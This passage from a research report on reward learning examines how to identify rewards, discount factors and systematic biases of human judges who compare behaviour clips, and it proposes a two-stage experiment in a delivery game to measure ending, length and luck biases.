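Economists have worked on a similar problem under the name *dynamic discrete choice*, the study of people who make a series of choices with lasting consequences. In a task with ten states and three actions, a complete record of behaviour provides two independent probabilities per state, or 20 numbers, while the reward function has 30. Even if the discount factor and the effects of each action are known, ten rewards still have to be assumed. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes one common solution, which is to assume that the reward of one action is known in every state, for example that doing nothing is always worth 0. If this assumption is wrong, the model still fits the behaviour perfectly, but its rewards are wrong and its predictions about new situations may be too.

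To infer the discount factor as well, economists can use an *exclusion restriction*, an assumption that some factor affects one part of the model but not another. Suppose a courier can load a parcel or rest, and resting is worth 0. She follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1:

- When the order has been cancelled, she loads the parcel 27% of the time, so loading is worth −1.
- When the delivery is tomorrow, she loads it 73% of the time, so loading and tomorrow's delivery are together worth 1, and the delivery alone is worth 2 today.
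- When she can deliver a loaded parcel immediately, she does so 98% of the time, so an immediate delivery is worth 4.

A day's delay halves the value of a delivery, so her discount factor is 0.5. This assumes that loading is equally unpleasant whether or not the order stands. But loading may be worth −1 only when it is pointless, and 0 otherwise. Tomorrow's delivery is then worth 1 today and her discount factor is 0.25, although her behaviour is the same.

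The review cites a proof that restrictions on rewards can identify the discount factor when people's beliefs about the future are correct. Another proof shows that observing people in two environments that work differently enough can identify their rewards up to a constant. The review also reports that some predictions about new situations hold even when the reward function is ambiguous, so a designer may not always need to resolve the ambiguity.

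Exclusion restrictions look promising for studying judges because a researcher controls what the judges see. Swapping the left and right clips on the screen can't change which behaviour is better. If the question is about the decision, changing the luck that followed it can't change the right answer either. When such a change affects the verdicts, the effect measures a bias, provided that everyone accepts the restriction.

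### Judges of segments

Almost all the work in this section so far concerns people who act. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) is closer to this report's topic, because it studies someone who evaluates behaviour and may misunderstand what she sees. In its example, a judge rates pieces of code and doesn't notice that one has a security flaw.

Suppose working code is worth 10 and a security flaw lowers that by 6. The judge gives 10 to a program with no flaw, 4 to one whose flaw she notices and 10 to one whose flaw she misses. A learner can recover both values if its model of the judge correctly includes which flaw she missed. If the model assumes she sees every flaw, the learner has to fit one penalty to flawed programs that scored 4 and 10, and its best estimate is 3. If she misses both flaws, no learner can find the penalty, because it doesn't affect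 any of her scores. The paper shows that a learner can sometimes infer the right values from a mistaken judge, but the argument requires the learner to have a correct model of what she believes.

Tung and colleagues and Marklund and Van Roy came closer to learning both the bias and the reward from comparisons, but their simulated judges followed the learner's formula exactly. Ghosal and colleagues used real judges but fitted only a single β. None of these studies learned a systematic bias and an unknown reward together from real people's comparisons of segments.

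### An experiment with known rewards

Such an experiment could start with a game like Knox and colleagues' delivery game. Judges would learn what each event is worth, play until they knew the values well and then compare clips. The screen should not show totals, since a similar display made judging too easy in Ghosal and colleagues' study. All judges would get the same question, such as which clip shows the better decisions.

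The researchers could then fit an evaluation rule with a separate parameter for each bias:

score = expected sum / nᵈ + e × last reward + l × luck

Here n is the number of steps, and the expected sum is what the actions in the clip would earn on average. Luck is what they actually earned minus that average. A judge with d = 0 counts length in full, and one with d = 1 averages the steps. The parameter e is the extra weight on the last step. A judge with l = 0 ignores luck, and one with l = 1 counts it in full.

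Each parameter needs pairs of clips that differ in only one respect and start and finish in the same states. The table gives three examples with β = 1.

| What varies | First clip | Second clip | Unbiased judge prefers second | Biased judge prefers second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 3 | 50% | 73% (e = 0.5) |
| Length | Eight steps of −1 | Four steps of −1 | 98% | 70% (d = 0.5) |
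| Luck | A gamble loses 4, then three steps of 1 | The same gamble wins 1, then three steps of 1 | 50% | 73% (l = 0.2) |

The gamble comes first so that both clips in the last pair end the same way, which separates outcome bias from a preference for good endings. Pairs that differ only in an ordinary middle step would help to measure β, which is possible here because the scale of the rewards is known. About 400 judgements of the first pair would be enough to estimate e as 0.5, give or take 0.06. Similar pairs with larger penalties could test for loss aversion.

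In the second stage, the same judges would learn a new game with different events and values, and the researchers would hide the values from the learning programs. One program would use the rule fitted in the first game to infer the new rewards. The others would assume plain sums, fit only β, or fit the rule and the rewards together without calibration. The researchers would train a robot on each learned reward function and measure how much true reward it earned. Accuracy in predicting verdicts would be a poor way to compare the programs, because the program that learned least about rewards in Shah and colleagues' tests predicted actions best.

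The researchers could also use the hidden values to fit the rule again in the second game and test whether the bias is the same in both. If e had fallen from 0.5 to 0.1, a judge would treat a last step worth 3 as if it were worth 3.3. The learner would divide by 1.5 instead of 1.1 and infer 2.2, which is further from the true value than the uncorrected 3.3.

The hardest stage would use judges' own values, which the researchers haven't taught them and can't look up. The researchers could find pairs of clips that the corrected and uncorrected reward functions rank differently, explain the difference to the judge and ask which ranking she endorses. Half the judges should hear the argument for the correction first and half should hear it last, because people who form a preference while answering may agree with whichever argument they heard most recently.
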